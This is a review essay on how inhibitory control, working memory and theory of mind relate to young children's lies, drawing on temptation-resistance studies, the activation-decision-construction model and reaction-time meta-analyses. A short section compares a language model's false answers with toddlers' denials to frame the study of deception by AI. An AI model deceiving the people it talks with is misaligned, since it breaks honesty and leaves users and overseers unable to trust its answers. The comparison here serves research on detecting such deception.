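# Executive function, inhibitory control and working memory in children's lying, and what they imply for deception by AI

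## What counts as a lie and how children's lying is tested

Children begin to lie at about two and a half years of age, and psychologists have studied their lying for more than a century. Most of the research concerns small, self-serving lies, such as denying breaking a rule. Many preschool children tell such lies, but most of them give the truth away as soon as an adult asks a follow-up question. Psychologists explain this partly by what children understand about other people's minds, and partly by executive function, the mental processes that control thought and action in pursuit of a goal. They still disagree about how much each contributes. The question also interests people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that deceived someone over a long conversation would also have to keep its answers consistent.

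The usual experiment is the temptation resistance task, in which an adult forbids a child to look at a toy and then gives her the chance to look. Trum reproduces a typical exchange in an article on psychologist Victoria Talwar's laboratory at McGill University. The adult asks a child who has peeked whether she looked at the toy, and she says no. When the adult asks what she thinks the toy is, she answers that it is a red doggie. Asked why she thinks so, she says she saw it.

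Her "no" is the initial lie. Lie maintenance means keeping later answers consistent with that lie, and she fails at it twice, first by naming a toy she should not be able to name and then by explaining how she knew. Psychologists call this semantic leakage, which means revealing something one could not know if the lie were true. Children can learn to tell an initial lie years before they can maintain it. In Talwar's laboratory, 74 percent of the children who peeked lied about it, but those under seven usually had trouble sustaining the story. So when a study reports that better liars have better memory or self-control, it matters which of the two skills the researchers measured.

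### Lies, mistakes and wishes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements* (Ahern, Lyon and Quas, 2011) takes essentially this definition from Clara and William Stern, who published an observational study of children's memory, testimony and lying in 1909. A child has still lied if nobody believes her. A child who says there are biscuits left, not knowing that her brother ate them, is mistaken rather than lying. A child who calls a block a cake during a game is not lying either, because although she knows it is not a cake, she is not trying to fool anyone.

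The Sterns thought that many early "lies" were pseudo-lies, meaning mistaken claims and impulsive utterances. Ahern and colleagues turn this into a scale of awareness. Someone who makes a mistake does not know that her statement is false, while someone who blurts out a falsehood may know the truth but not be attending to it, because she is thinking about what she wants. A toddler's "no" is a likely example of an impulsive falsehood. Children use the word to reject things they dislike before they use it to deny facts, so "no" in reply to "Did you peek?" may mean something closer to "I wish I hadn't". It may also be little more than a reflex, and toddlers do make both kinds of error, saying "no" when they peeked and "yes" when they didn't.

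Of the other explanations for a child's false denial, forgetting is the easiest to rule out. In an experiment that Ahern and colleagues discuss, Polak and Harris (1999) encouraged some children to touch a guitar while the adult was away and forbade others to touch it. All the children who had permission later admitted touching it, while a substantial share of the forbidden group denied it, so the deniers presumably remembered too. But the forbidden children also had more reason to wish they hadn't touched the guitar, so the experiment doesn't show whether their denials were lies or expressions of that wish.

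Ahern and colleagues tried to separate them by keeping the truth in plain view. They taught 158 children, aged two years seven months to five years seven months, a game in which a child won a coin for claiming to have a bird while she looked at a picture of a fish. A child could answer some questions correctly just by wanting to win ("Do you win?"), but others required her to say something false about the picture ("Do you have a fish?", "What do you have?"). Children under about three and a half scored 67 percent on the questions about winning, 53 percent on the yes-or-no questions about the picture (no better than guessing) and 35 percent on the open question. Children in the next age group, up to four and a half, scored 83, 79 and 73 percent. Only one of the 41 youngest children gave the winning answer every time.

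The experimenter had set the rule of this game herself, so nobody was fooled. The results therefore bear on when children can knowingly say something false, which is only half of lying. They are still a reason to treat a bare denial from a two-year-old as weaker evidence of a lie than the same denial from a four-year-old.

### The mental capacities and their tests

Diamond (2016), in *Conclusion about interventions programs and approaches*, names three core skills within executive function: inhibitory control, working memory and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules or points of view). Planning builds on these skills.

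Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a strong but unwanted response. The response that comes first unless one holds it back is the prepotent response, and many tests of inhibitory control work by setting one up. In the day–night task the child has to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Children learn fairly easily to say "sun" to an abstract pattern, as Ahern and colleagues note, but find it hard to say "sun" to a picture of a moon, so the difficulty lies in overriding the true name. They do not master the day–night task until about six. For two-year-olds there is the shape Stroop, in which the child must point to a small fruit drawn inside a large one although the large one catches the eye. (The name comes from a test for older people, who have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.)

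In other tests the child only has to wait. In the gift delay task, an adult leaves a gift bag with the child, tells her not to look inside and goes to fetch a bow. The snack delay task works the same way with food. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022), an adult put a crisp under a transparent cup, told the child she could have it when the adult came back, and left the room for 60 seconds when the children were 18 months old and 90 seconds when they were two. The score was the number of seconds the child waited, which averaged 29 at 18 months and 64 at two years.

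Researchers classify both kinds of test as measures of inhibitory control, but a child who is waiting has little to keep in mind. In the day–night task, she must remember an odd rule and give the answer it requires while suppressing the natural one, so her score partly reflects working memory. Lying may therefore be linked to performance on one kind of test but not the other.

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using or updating it. It is commonly measured by digit span, in which an adult reads out increasingly long strings of digits and the child repeats each one, either in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span), until she fails. Forward span mostly requires holding the digits in mind, while backward span also requires rearranging them, so it fits the definition better. Some researchers, including Zhao, Shang and colleagues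 (2021) in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, add the two into a single score. Tests of planning are rarer. Williams (2015), in *The Development of Lie-telling*, asked two-year-olds to collect toy kittens from buckets around a room and bring them to their mother by the shortest walk.

Much of the evidence on these capacities consists of correlation coefficients (r), which measure how closely two scores rise and fall together. An r of 1 means the scores fit a rising straight line exactly, −1 means they fit a falling one exactly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. In another of Williams's studies, of 79 children aged six to twelve, scores on digit span and a Stroop test correlated at r = 0.275, so they shared about 8 percent of their variation (0.275 squared).

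Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others want, know and believe. Psychologists treat it as separate from executive function. A first-order belief is what someone believes about the world. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) describe the classic test of whether children understand such beliefs: Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, Ann moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. From about age four, children typically point to the basket, while most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is.

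A second-order belief is what someone believes about another person's belief. Williams tested it with stories in which something moves unexpectedly and the child must work out, for example, where John thinks Emma will go to buy ice cream. Children start to pass these tests at around six or seven. Other tests are easier than the Sally story. When Zhao and colleagues first tested their 97 Chinese preschoolers, at an average age of 46 months, a third understood that another person may not know something they know themselves, while only a tenth passed the false-belief test. That difference could matter for lying, because a child who denies peeking may need to understand only that the adult did not see her.

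### The two lying tasks

In Williams's version of the temptation resistance task for two-year-olds, the child sits with her back to a table. An assistant puts a toy on the table that makes an identifiable sound, such as a quacking duck, and the child guesses what it is without turning round. After two rounds the assistant brings out a third toy whose sound doesn't identify it (classical music from a play wand), tells the child not to turn round, and leaves for a minute while hidden cameras record her. The assistant returns without knowing whether the child peeked, covers the toy with a cloth and asks her if she did. The assistant then asks what she thinks the toy is and why she thinks that. The answer about peeking shows whether she tells the initial lie, and the other two test whether she can maintain it. With toddlers who may not be willing to stay alone, some researchers remain in the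 room and turn their backs.

This is a good design because nobody tells the child to lie, she has a motive of her own, and the recording shows what really happened. But only children who peek can lie about peeking. That mattered little in Williams's sample, where 58 of 65 children peeked. When Białecka-Pikul and colleagues gave a similar task, with the toy under a box, to 252 Polish children aged two and a half, only 89 peeked. The children who resisted had also waited longer for the snack six months earlier (73 seconds on average, against 47 for the peekers). So a researcher who compares liars with confessors to see whether liars have good inhibitory control may be leaving out many of the children with the most control, because they never peeked.

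How researchers score the answers also matters with children this young. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues counted 24 of their peekers as liars. Half of those had said "no" when asked whether they had peeked. The other half had not answered that question, and then did not name the toy correctly when the adult asked what was in the box. A two-year-old who does this might be concealing the peek, but might equally have stopped paying attention. Confessions are ambiguous as well. Ahern and colleagues suspect that some of the younger children who admit peeking could lie but are unwilling to.

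The hide-and-seek task does not require the child to break a rule. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, the child first learns a simple game in which she hides a sticker in one of two cups and wins if the experimenter guesses the wrong cup. For the test, she picks ten favourite stickers and hides one on each of ten trials while the experimenter's eyes are closed. The experimenter then opens her eyes, asks where the sticker is, and always chooses the cup that the child indicates, so the child keeps a sticker only by misleading her. The score is the number of misleading answers out of ten.

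Every child can contribute to this measure, and it gives ten observations per child, whereas the temptation resistance task gives one, a denial or a confession. The children misled the experimenter on an average of 4.55 of the ten trials at the first session and 8.43 about eight months later. At the first session, the standard deviation (the spread of scores around the average) was 4.56, close to the largest possible for a score out of ten with that average. Most of the children must therefore have misled the experimenter either on nearly every trial or on hardly any.

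It is harder to establish what the child is thinking when she points to the empty cup. Klafka (2021), in *The development of lying in young children*, objects that she may be pointing to where she wants the adult to look, without intending to create a false belief. In many versions of the task, experimenters also tell the child to trick the seeker, so these versions do not measure spontaneous lying. And if the adult follows the child's pointing ten times in a row, she has many chances to learn that pointing to the empty cup wins the reward. In Klafka's own experiments, which compared a competitor with a friend, three-year-olds misled selectively but two-year-olds did not. This makes indiscriminate pointing an unlikely explanation at age three, but it seems to be weaker evidence against wishful pointing, because a child who pointed to where she wanted each person to look would behave the same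 way. Finally, each trial in the standard game starts afresh with no follow-up questions, so the score does not measure how well a child can maintain a lie.

### Language models and the comparison with children

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. With further training it can hold conversations and carry out tasks. Its context window is the text it can take into account when it produces its next words, which normally includes the conversation so far. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user may not see them. Children's lying is useful for thinking about deception by such systems because a model's false answer, like a toddler's false "no", may be an error, a habitual phrase or an attempt to mislead. The child studies also offer ways to distinguish these, using situations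 in which the researcher knows the truth, the child has a motive to hide it, and the researcher asks follow-up questions. The comparison is limited with respect to memory, because a child has to remember what she said a minute ago, whereas a model's earlier answers normally remain in its context window word for word.

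## Why lying should take more mental control than telling the truth

A child who has peeked at a toy can answer "Did you peek?" honestly by reporting what she remembers. To lie, she has to hold back that memory and say something else, which is the basic reason psychologists expect lying to take more mental control than telling the truth. Since 2003, Jeffrey Walczyk and his colleagues have developed the activation-decision-construction model to explain in detail what requires the extra effort. They built it for adults answering questions, and it rests on the assumption that the truth is the prepotent response, meaning the one that comes to mind most readily.

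### The steps of a lie

Walczyk, Roper and colleagues (2003), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying lying to questions*, proposed that liars take two steps that honest speakers don't, deciding to lie and then constructing the lie. Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, describe a fuller version that begins with activation, in which hearing a question brings the true answer from long-term memory into working memory, usually automatically. A child who has seen a red toy dog under the cloth will think of it, whether or not she wants to, when the adult asks what the toy is. According to *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, activation also takes theory of mind, because the speaker must work out what the questioner wants to know.

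Next, the speaker decides whether to tell the truth. *A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies* (Walczyk, Harris and colleagues, 2014) revised the model to treat this step as weighing gains and losses. *An empirical test of the decision to lie component* (2016) explains that the model requires people only to choose as if they were using a formula, not to do sums in their heads. *Utilizing the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory to predict children's hypothetical decisions to deceive* (Wyman, Cassidy and Talwar, 2021) applied the same formula to children. Past experience and emotion guide the choice, so this step depends on motives and social knowledge as well as executive function.

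A speaker who decides to lie must use inhibitory control to hold back the true answer, and must construct a false one that is plausible and does not contradict itself or anything the listener knows. Liars often make a false answer easier to construct by changing the truth only slightly. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, explain that constructing a lie uses working memory to hold the truth and the developing lie together. They add that it also uses cognitive flexibility, because most lies mix true and false details and the liar has to switch between them.

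The 2014 revision adds a fourth step, action, in which the liar delivers the lie while trying to seem sincere. She may have to watch her own behaviour and look for signs that the listener doubts her.

In this account, a liar has to keep the truth active in working memory, because she builds the lie from it and needs to remember what to avoid. At the same time, she has to stop herself from saying it. Researchers therefore expect lying to depend on both working memory and inhibitory control.

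Walczyk and colleagues tested the two original steps by timing people's answers. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 92 adults to answer personal questions either truthfully or deceptively, and the liars took reliably longer. In the second, 121 adults told the truth, lied, or lied only when a question touched on sensitive information. The last group had to decide whether to lie at each question, and deciding added further time when the question was open-ended, meaning it had more than two possible answers. "Did you peek?" has only two, so this evidence for a separate decision step does not apply to a child's denial. The choice was also artificial, because the experimenters had told people which kind of question to lie about. *Telling Lies* points out that researchers have rarely studied how people decide to lie, probably because telling people when to lie is much easier.

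### Whether the truth comes first

Lying should take inhibitory control only if the truth is the prepotent response, which the liar must hold back. Several experiments with adults suggest that the truth does come first. *Lying Relies on the Truth* describes one in which Duran and colleagues (2010) asked people yes-or-no questions about their lives. People answered by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards a "yes" or a "no" in the corners of a large screen. When they lied, their arms veered towards the true answer on the way to the false one. Similarly, Verschuere and Shalvi report in *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?* that recordings of muscle activity show even successful liars preparing the truthful response first.

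Lying also seems to be harder when the truth is well rehearsed. Walczyk and colleagues found that people had the most difficulty lying about truths they had often told, which they compare to the interference in the Stroop test. Someone who has given her real name thousands of times should find it harder to give a false one than to lie about what she had for lunch last Tuesday.

These findings show that the true and false answers compete, but not that people lie by suppressing the truth. The false answer might simply gain strength until it wins. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* tried to distinguish these explanations with delta plots, which show how much longer lies take than truths among each person's fastest responses, then among progressively slower ones. This gap usually widens as responses get slower. If people are suppressing the truth, and suppression takes a moment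 to work, the gap should level off among the slowest responses. The shape of the plots varied with people's inhibitory skill, which supports a role for suppression. But when Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues reviewed this and several other studies in *Lying Takes Time* (2017), they judged the evidence for active inhibition inconclusive.

### Children who must point away from the prize

Researchers studying deception in young children have mostly looked at misleading gestures. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues describe experiments in which a child watches someone hide a reward in one of two opaque containers. The child must indicate one of them to a competitor, such as a robber puppet, who will keep whatever is in it. Three-year-olds typically indicate the container with the reward, whereas four-year-olds have no trouble misleading the competitor.

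The younger children might not understand that they could give the competitor a false belief, or they might understand it but be unable to stop themselves from pointing at the thing they want. Russell, Mauthner, Sharpe and Tidswell (1991) explored this with the windows task, in which the child can see a chocolate in one of two boxes and has to point to the empty box to win it. *Strategic Game Playing in Children Through the Windows Task* (Samuels et al., 1996) summarises their finding that three-year-olds, unlike older children, consistently failed to adopt the winning strategy, and that most gave the wrong response on every trial. They kept pointing at the chocolate even though they lost it each time, which looks much more like a failure of inhibition than a failure to learn.

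The windows task doesn't measure inhibition alone. Russell, Hala and Hill (2003), in *The automated windows task*, call it a hybrid of an executive task and a theory-of-mind task. The child has to infer that pointing to the empty box is useful while a competitor is present, and then keep pointing there over many trials. A child who never makes the inference will point to the chocolate every time, however good her self-control.

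More seriously, Samuels and colleagues could not reproduce the result. They first gave children five versions of the task, four with simplified instructions and one that aimed to keep the original wording, and children did well in all five. In a second experiment they tried to copy the 1991 conditions exactly, and the children again had little difficulty. Performance was also unrelated to scores on standard theory-of-mind tests. Samuels and colleagues concluded that children as young as three can override the urge to point at something they want. This agrees with Klafka's finding that three-year-olds misled a competitor but not a friend. The windows task is therefore poor evidence that three-year-olds lack the control needed to deceive.

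Carlson, Moses and Hix (1998) compared deceptive pointing with less habitual ways of misleading someone. A child who doesn't understand deception should fail with any method, but a child who fails because she is in the habit of pointing correctly should do better with the less habitual ones. According to Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, the 1998 results suggest that three-year-olds' difficulty with deceptive pointing may come from a failure to inhibit.

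This design is better than the windows task because it changes the inhibitory demand itself. But it tests the habit of pointing at a prize, which a child doesn't have to resist when she answers a question aloud. She might have a similar habit of telling the truth, but experiments on pointing can't establish that.

### How much longer a lie takes

The best evidence on spoken or typed answers comes from adults, and most of it is reaction times. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total, that used a computer to time truthful and deceptive responses. About half used the Sheffield lie test, in which people answer simple questions and the colour of the text tells them whether to lie. Many others used the concealed information test, in which people see something they know, such as a detail of a mock crime, among similar items they don't know, and deny recognising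 it.

In the 90 studies that reported average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The difference was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield lie test and 49 in the concealed information test. Suchotzki and colleagues also calculated a standardised difference (d) of 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

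The d of 1.05 comes from comparing each person's lies with their own truthful answers. Suchotzki and colleagues divided the average gap by a standard deviation adjusted for the correlation (r) between a person's lie times and truth times. If both sets of times are equally spread out, the adjusted figure is the ordinary standard deviation multiplied by √(2 − 2r). When a study did not report r, the researchers usually assumed 0.88, which makes the multiplier 0.49. A d of 1.05 then corresponds to a gap of about half the ordinary standard deviation between people. So most people are slower when they lie, but many quick liars still answer faster than slow truth-tellers.

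None of the 114 studies found that lies were significantly faster than truths. But Suchotzki and colleagues had removed one study with a very large effect in the opposite direction (d = −6.9). In that study, people answered "no" on nine trials out of ten, including all the trials on which they lied, and answered "yes" only on some of the truthful ones. The researchers had good reason to exclude it, because it confounded lying with saying "no". Still, it shows that habit can reverse the usual pattern, since a false "no" can come faster than a true "yes" when "no" is the routine answer.

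It is less clear how much of this applies outside the laboratory. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews found almost no difference in response time between lies and truthful answers (d = 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues attribute this to crude measurement, since many of those studies used stopwatches, took few measurements and let people answer at their own pace. But they accept that their own result may not extend to face-to-face conversation. People can also hide the difference if they know about it. In 17 studies that taught participants how to beat the test, for example by slowing their truthful answers, the average effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

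In almost all these experiments, the researchers tell people when to lie. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* explains that this removes the decision step, and that the action step is also removed because nobody is watching the liar's face. Any remaining difficulty must come from activating the truth or constructing the lie. The offenders in that study made nearly twice as many errors when they lied as when they told the truth, so those two steps can be difficult by themselves. Emotion could also contribute, because lying may be more arousing than telling the truth, and people respond more slowly to emotional material. Reaction times show that lying slows people down, but they don't show which mental capacity it strains.

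### What happens when people have less capacity to spare

If lying uses up limited mental capacity, reducing that capacity should slow lies further and leave truths mostly unaffected. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction by pooling 21 studies, with 792 participants in total. To reduce capacity, most of the studies gave people a second task, such as remembering a string of letters, while others deprived them of sleep, put them under time pressure or questioned them in a foreign language.

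Contrary to the prediction, the extra mental load narrowed the gap in response time between lies and truths. Without the load, truths took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies took 1,205, a gap of 186 milliseconds. With it, truths took 1,054 and lies took 1,201, a gap of 147. The load slowed truths a little and barely affected lies. Only two of the 21 studies found a significantly larger gap under load, while eight found a significantly smaller one.

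The evidence that the gap shrinks is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't grow. The three foreign-language experiments produced the clearest reduction, and the twelve that used a second task showed no reliable change. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that a heavy mental burden may slow truthful answers to the speed of lies, as a traffic jam slows fast cars to the speed of slow ones. If so, telling the truth also takes some capacity, and the truth comes to mind automatically, as in Walczyk's model, only when the mind isn't busy with something else. A child with little working memory might then find both lying and telling the truth difficult, so the gap between them wouldn't necessarily be wider than in other children.

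Age offers another test, because inhibitory control improves through childhood and declines later in life. For *From junior to senior Pinocchio*, Debey, De Schryver and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,005 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 77. Participants took a spoken version of the Sheffield lie test, with questions such as "Can pigs fly?". They also took a stop-signal task, in which they pressed a key for each letter that appeared but had to hold back if they heard a tone. The researchers varied the delay before the tone to estimate how long each person needed to stop a response. A shorter time means better inhibitory control.

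| Age | Extra errors when lying (percentage points) | Extra time when lying (milliseconds) | Time needed to stop a response (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 5.2 | 135 | 299 |
| 9–12 | 5.3 | 133 | 257 |
| 13–17 | 3.8 | 138 | 229 |
| 18–29 | 2.6 | 146 | 196 |
| 30–44 | 4.1 | 278 | 203 |
| 45–59 | 4.6 | 307 | 211 |
| 60–77 | 6.0 | 332 | 215 |

The errors follow the expected pattern. The questions were yes-or-no, so an error on a lie trial meant telling the truth by mistake. Children aged six to eight did this on 20 percent of lie trials, and people aged 18 to 29 on 9 percent. Part of that difference arose because the children were less accurate in general. They also got 15 percent of the truthful trials wrong, compared with 6 percent for the young adults. But lying also added the fewest errors among young adults, who were the quickest to stop a response.

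The response times fit much less well. The youngest children needed about 100 milliseconds longer than young adults to stop a response, yet lying slowed them down no more than it slowed the young adults. The extra time needed to lie was nearly twice as long in people aged 30 to 44 as in those aged 18 to 29, although the two groups took about the same time to stop a response. Debey and colleagues conclude that lying ability generally rises and falls with inhibitory control, but their figures support this for errors and not for speed. Something else must slow down middle-aged liars, perhaps the need to keep switching between truth and lies.

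Both measures were also noisy. When the researchers split the trials in half and compared the two sets of scores, the reliability was 0.45 for stopping time and 0.38 for the youngest children's extra lying time (1 would be perfect). The British Psychological Society's *How do lying skill and frequency change through life* adds that the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, and that the lies had none of the emotional consequences of real ones. The study's youngest participants were also six, and children start lying years earlier.

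### When a lie is the easier answer

McCornack and colleagues (2014) reject the idea that lying is inherently harder than telling the truth, writing that "high cognitive load is not intrinsic to deceptive discourse production" (quoted in Verschuere and Shalvi). According to their information manipulation theory, people try to communicate efficiently, and they lie when a lie gets them what they want with less effort than the truth. For example, someone who dislikes a present can say "I love it" at once, whereas an honest and tactful reply takes some thought.

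Experiments that let people choose whether to lie give some support to the view that resisting the temptation to lie takes self-control. Verschuere and Shalvi describe two in which people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting higher numbers. The experimenters could tell whether the group was lying from the overall distribution of reports. People who had to report quickly claimed higher numbers than people who could take their time. Other experimenters have found more lying among people who are sleep-deprived, or who have just done a task meant to drain their self-control. The last finding deserves less weight because, as Verschuere and colleagues note, other researchers have challenged whether such tasks drain self-control.

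The dice results fit poorly with the assumption that the truth is always prepotent. If it were, time pressure should make people report the number they rolled. Verschuere and Shalvi propose that the truth comes naturally when people have no clear reason to lie, but that lying can become the automatic response when it brings an important benefit. They present this as a hypothesis to test. It would explain why the dice experiments and the reaction-time studies disagree, since participants in most reaction-time studies lie because the experimenter tells them to and gain nothing from it.

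The two sets of results may also concern different steps in lying. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that the dice experiments measure whether people lie, while reaction-time experiments measure how much effort lying takes once people have to do it. A tempting reward could make the decision to lie very quick without making the lie any easier to construct. Claiming a six instead of a four also requires almost no construction, so the dice experiments would hardly show that step's effect even if constructing a lie usually takes a lot of effort.

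Rehearsal is a second exception, and Walczyk and colleagues expanded their model to include it. A person who has prepared a lie only has to remember to tell it, not decide whether to. She also recalls an answer and adjusts it to the situation instead of constructing one. Both should take less effort. The evidence on practice is mixed, however. In *Practice Effects Workload and Reaction Time*, the difference between lies and truths stayed the same over three sessions, whereas Verschuere and Shalvi cite an experiment which suggests that frequent lying about a particular matter can remove the difference altogether. These findings may be compatible, because people in the three-session study practised telling the truth as well as lying, so the lie had little chance to become the stronger habit.

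Preparation may also affect how convincing a lie is. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues asked 400 adults to argue both for and against their real opinions on two issues, speaking about one without preparation and writing about the other. Other people then judged which statements were sincere. Of the abilities the researchers tested, which included working memory and task switching, only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was linked to convincing lies, and only when people spoke. This supports the idea that unprepared lies are more demanding, but it counts against the idea that executive function, at least as these tests measure it, makes adults convincing liars.

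### Which lies the model fits

Walczyk and colleagues limited the 2014 version of their theory to serious lies that people tell when asked for the truth. *Deception and Cognitive Load* therefore treats McCornack's and Walczyk's theories as complementary, with McCornack's covering the frequent everyday lies that people make up as they talk and Walczyk's covering lies with more at stake. Walczyk's theory also fits poorly when there is no truth to suppress, as may happen when someone invents a pleasant experience she never had. It fits best when a direct question brings a well-known truth to mind and the speaker has to make up a specific alternative on the spot.

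A child's first "no" after peeking meets only some of these conditions. The question is direct and she knows the answer, but she doesn't have to make up anything beyond a single word. She also has a strong motive to say "no", and a toddler may say it on impulse. She needs inhibitory control only if her first impulse is to confess. We can't assume that every toddler has that impulse, or that a language model has a prepotent truthful answer.

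The hide-and-seek task is also a poor match. There is only one other cup to point to, so the child doesn't have to make up a false answer, and resisting the urge to point to the sticker should get easier over the trials as pointing to the other cup becomes routine.

The follow-up questions in the temptation resistance task match the model much more closely. When the adult asks what the toy is, the child thinks of the toy and has to hold back its name and come up with something else she could plausibly have guessed. She usually can't prepare for this. Walczyk and colleagues recommend catching adult liars the same way, by bringing the truth to mind and then asking a question they don't expect. This should increase the mental load on liars alone. If they are right, working memory and inhibitory control should matter more for lie maintenance than for the initial lie.

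## Inhibitory control and children's first false denials

If a child has to hold back the truth to deny peeking, then among children who peek, those with better inhibitory control should be more likely to deny it. Several experiments have found this pattern in young children. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because toddlers often say "yes" when they haven't peeked, and because children with good inhibitory control are less likely to peek.

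Reports from home suggest that lying is already common at two. Charles Darwin wrote in 1877 that his son had tried to deceive him at about thirty months. Wilson, Smith and Ross (2003) observed families at home and found that 65 percent of two-year-olds and 94 percent of four-year-olds lied at least once. More recently, Elena Hoicka and her colleagues surveyed the parents of more than 750 children under four and identified 16 types of deception, including exaggerating and withholding information, according to Nautilus' *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday* (2026). These studies can't show whether inhibitory control matters, because researchers would need to test the children's control and know for certain what each child is hiding.

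### How many two- and three-year-olds lie

Angela Evans and Kang Lee were the first to use the temptation resistance task with children as young as two. Their paper, *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (2013), which The Secular Frontier's *Why be Skeptical?* (2014) quotes at length, describes 65 children aged two and three. The experimenter spent a minute rummaging in a bin with her back turned, and 52 of the children (80 percent) peeked at the toy. When she closed the bin loudly and stood up, 45 of the 52 had turned their backs to the toy again before she turned round. Evans and Lee take this as a sign that the children knew they weren't supposed to peek, so a belief that peeking was allowed probably doesn't explain why some of them then confessed.

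Overall, 40 percent of the children who peeked denied it. Evans and Lee report that a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked lied, as did most of the three-year-olds. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues mistakenly attribute the two-year-olds' 75 percent confession rate to the three-year-olds. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, gives a lying rate of 90 percent for children over 43 months.

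The 90 percent figure, and with it the evidence for a sudden rise in lying, comes from only ten children. According to the paper's table, as reported by The Secular Frontier, sixteen children were aged 43 to 48 months, ten of them peeked, and nine of those ten lied. In the younger groups, the rate was between 25 and 33 percent. Since 40 percent of all 52 peekers is about 21 liars, only about 12 of the 42 younger peekers lied, or 29 percent. So lying became the norm closer to three and a half than to three. The true rate at that age may well be lower than 90 percent, because Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, summarising other studies, put it at 50 to 60 percent even among four-year-olds.

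Evans and Lee also gave the children the shape Stroop (the test with small and large fruits) and the gift delay task. After controlling for age, they found that children who did better on the shape Stroop were more likely to lie, but gift delay scores did not predict lying. They concluded that two-year-olds may confess because they lack the executive function to lie, rather than because they are more moral than older children.

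The analysis must control for age because nine of the roughly 21 liars came from the oldest group. Otherwise, anything that increases between ages two and four, such as vocabulary or shoe size, would seem to predict lying. But controlling for age is hard when the lying rate jumps so abruptly, since statistical adjustments usually assume that it changes smoothly. A study of children closer together in age would be a better test.

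### Whispering and fetching kittens

In a 2016 study, Williams and three colleagues tested 65 children aged 27 to 35 months. Of the 58 who peeked, 17 (29 percent) denied it, and none of them kept up the lie under further questioning.

To measure inhibitory control, she showed the children ten pictures, mostly of familiar cartoon characters, and asked them to whisper each name. They earned three points for whispering, two for using an ordinary voice, one for mixing the two, and none for shouting. The liars averaged 26.6 out of 30 and the confessors 19.3, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations.

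The scoring makes this gap harder to interpret. A child who ignored the instruction to whisper and named every picture in an ordinary voice would score 20, slightly more than the average confessor. The confessors' scores also varied far more than the liars' (a standard deviation of 9.5 against 3.8), so some confessors must have scored well below 20. A child could do that by shouting or by slipping in and out of a whisper. Those children may have had poor inhibitory control, but they may also have been excited or not have understood what the adult wanted. A toddler who has trouble understanding instructions might also have trouble understanding the question "Did you peek?"

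The planning test separated the groups more clearly. Children had to collect toy kittens from buckets by the shortest walk, and liars averaged 1.04 out of 2 while confessors averaged 0.44. Williams suggests that the children who lied may have been better at foreseeing the consequences of each answer. But she points out that the shortest walk starts at the farther bucket, so a child has to resist going to the nearest kitten first. The test therefore measures inhibitory control as well as planning, and may measure it better than whispering does.

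Williams then used age and both test scores together to predict which peekers lied. Each extra point on the kitten test multiplied the odds of lying by 3.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 10.9. Each extra point for whispering multiplied the odds by 1.14, but the interval began at 1.001, barely above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. Only 17 children lied, so a few different answers could have changed either result. Liars and confessors did equally badly on tests of false belief, averaging 0.43 and 0.42 out of 2, so a better grasp of false belief doesn't explain why some children lied.

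Other studies found a similar link. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite one by Leduc and colleagues in which children of about three who were better at whispering were also more likely to lie. Williams reports that in Talwar and Lee (2008), which tested children aged three to eight, those who falsely denied peeking scored higher on a test of inhibitory control than those who confessed. That result extends the pattern beyond toddlers, but because the sample spans five years, how well the researchers accounted for age again matters a great deal.

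Talwar and Lee also proposed that lying develops in stages. They called the false denials of children under about four "primary lies", and accepted that a child who tells one may not be trying to make anyone believe something false. So even if inhibitory control helps toddlers make these denials, it may not be helping them to deceive.

### Waiting and choosing between responses

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of inhibitory control. Delay inhibition means holding back an action for a while, as when a child waits to open a present. Conflict inhibition means holding back one response while giving a different one, as in the shape Stroop.

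A false denial seems to require conflict inhibition, because the child has to hold back her confession and also say "no". A child who only holds back the confession will say nothing, as many toddlers do. When Białecka-Pikul and colleagues asked 61 peekers aged two and a half whether they had peeked, 24 gave no answer.

The best evidence for this distinction comes from Evans and Lee, who gave the same children both kinds of test and found that only the conflict test predicted lying. Whispering is also closer to a conflict task than to waiting, since the child has to replace her ordinary voice with a quieter one. Waiting did not predict lying in the Polish study either. At age two, the children who later lied had waited an average of 44 seconds for a snack, and those who later confessed had waited 48. At 18 months the averages were 28 and 44 seconds, but that difference could easily be due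 to chance.

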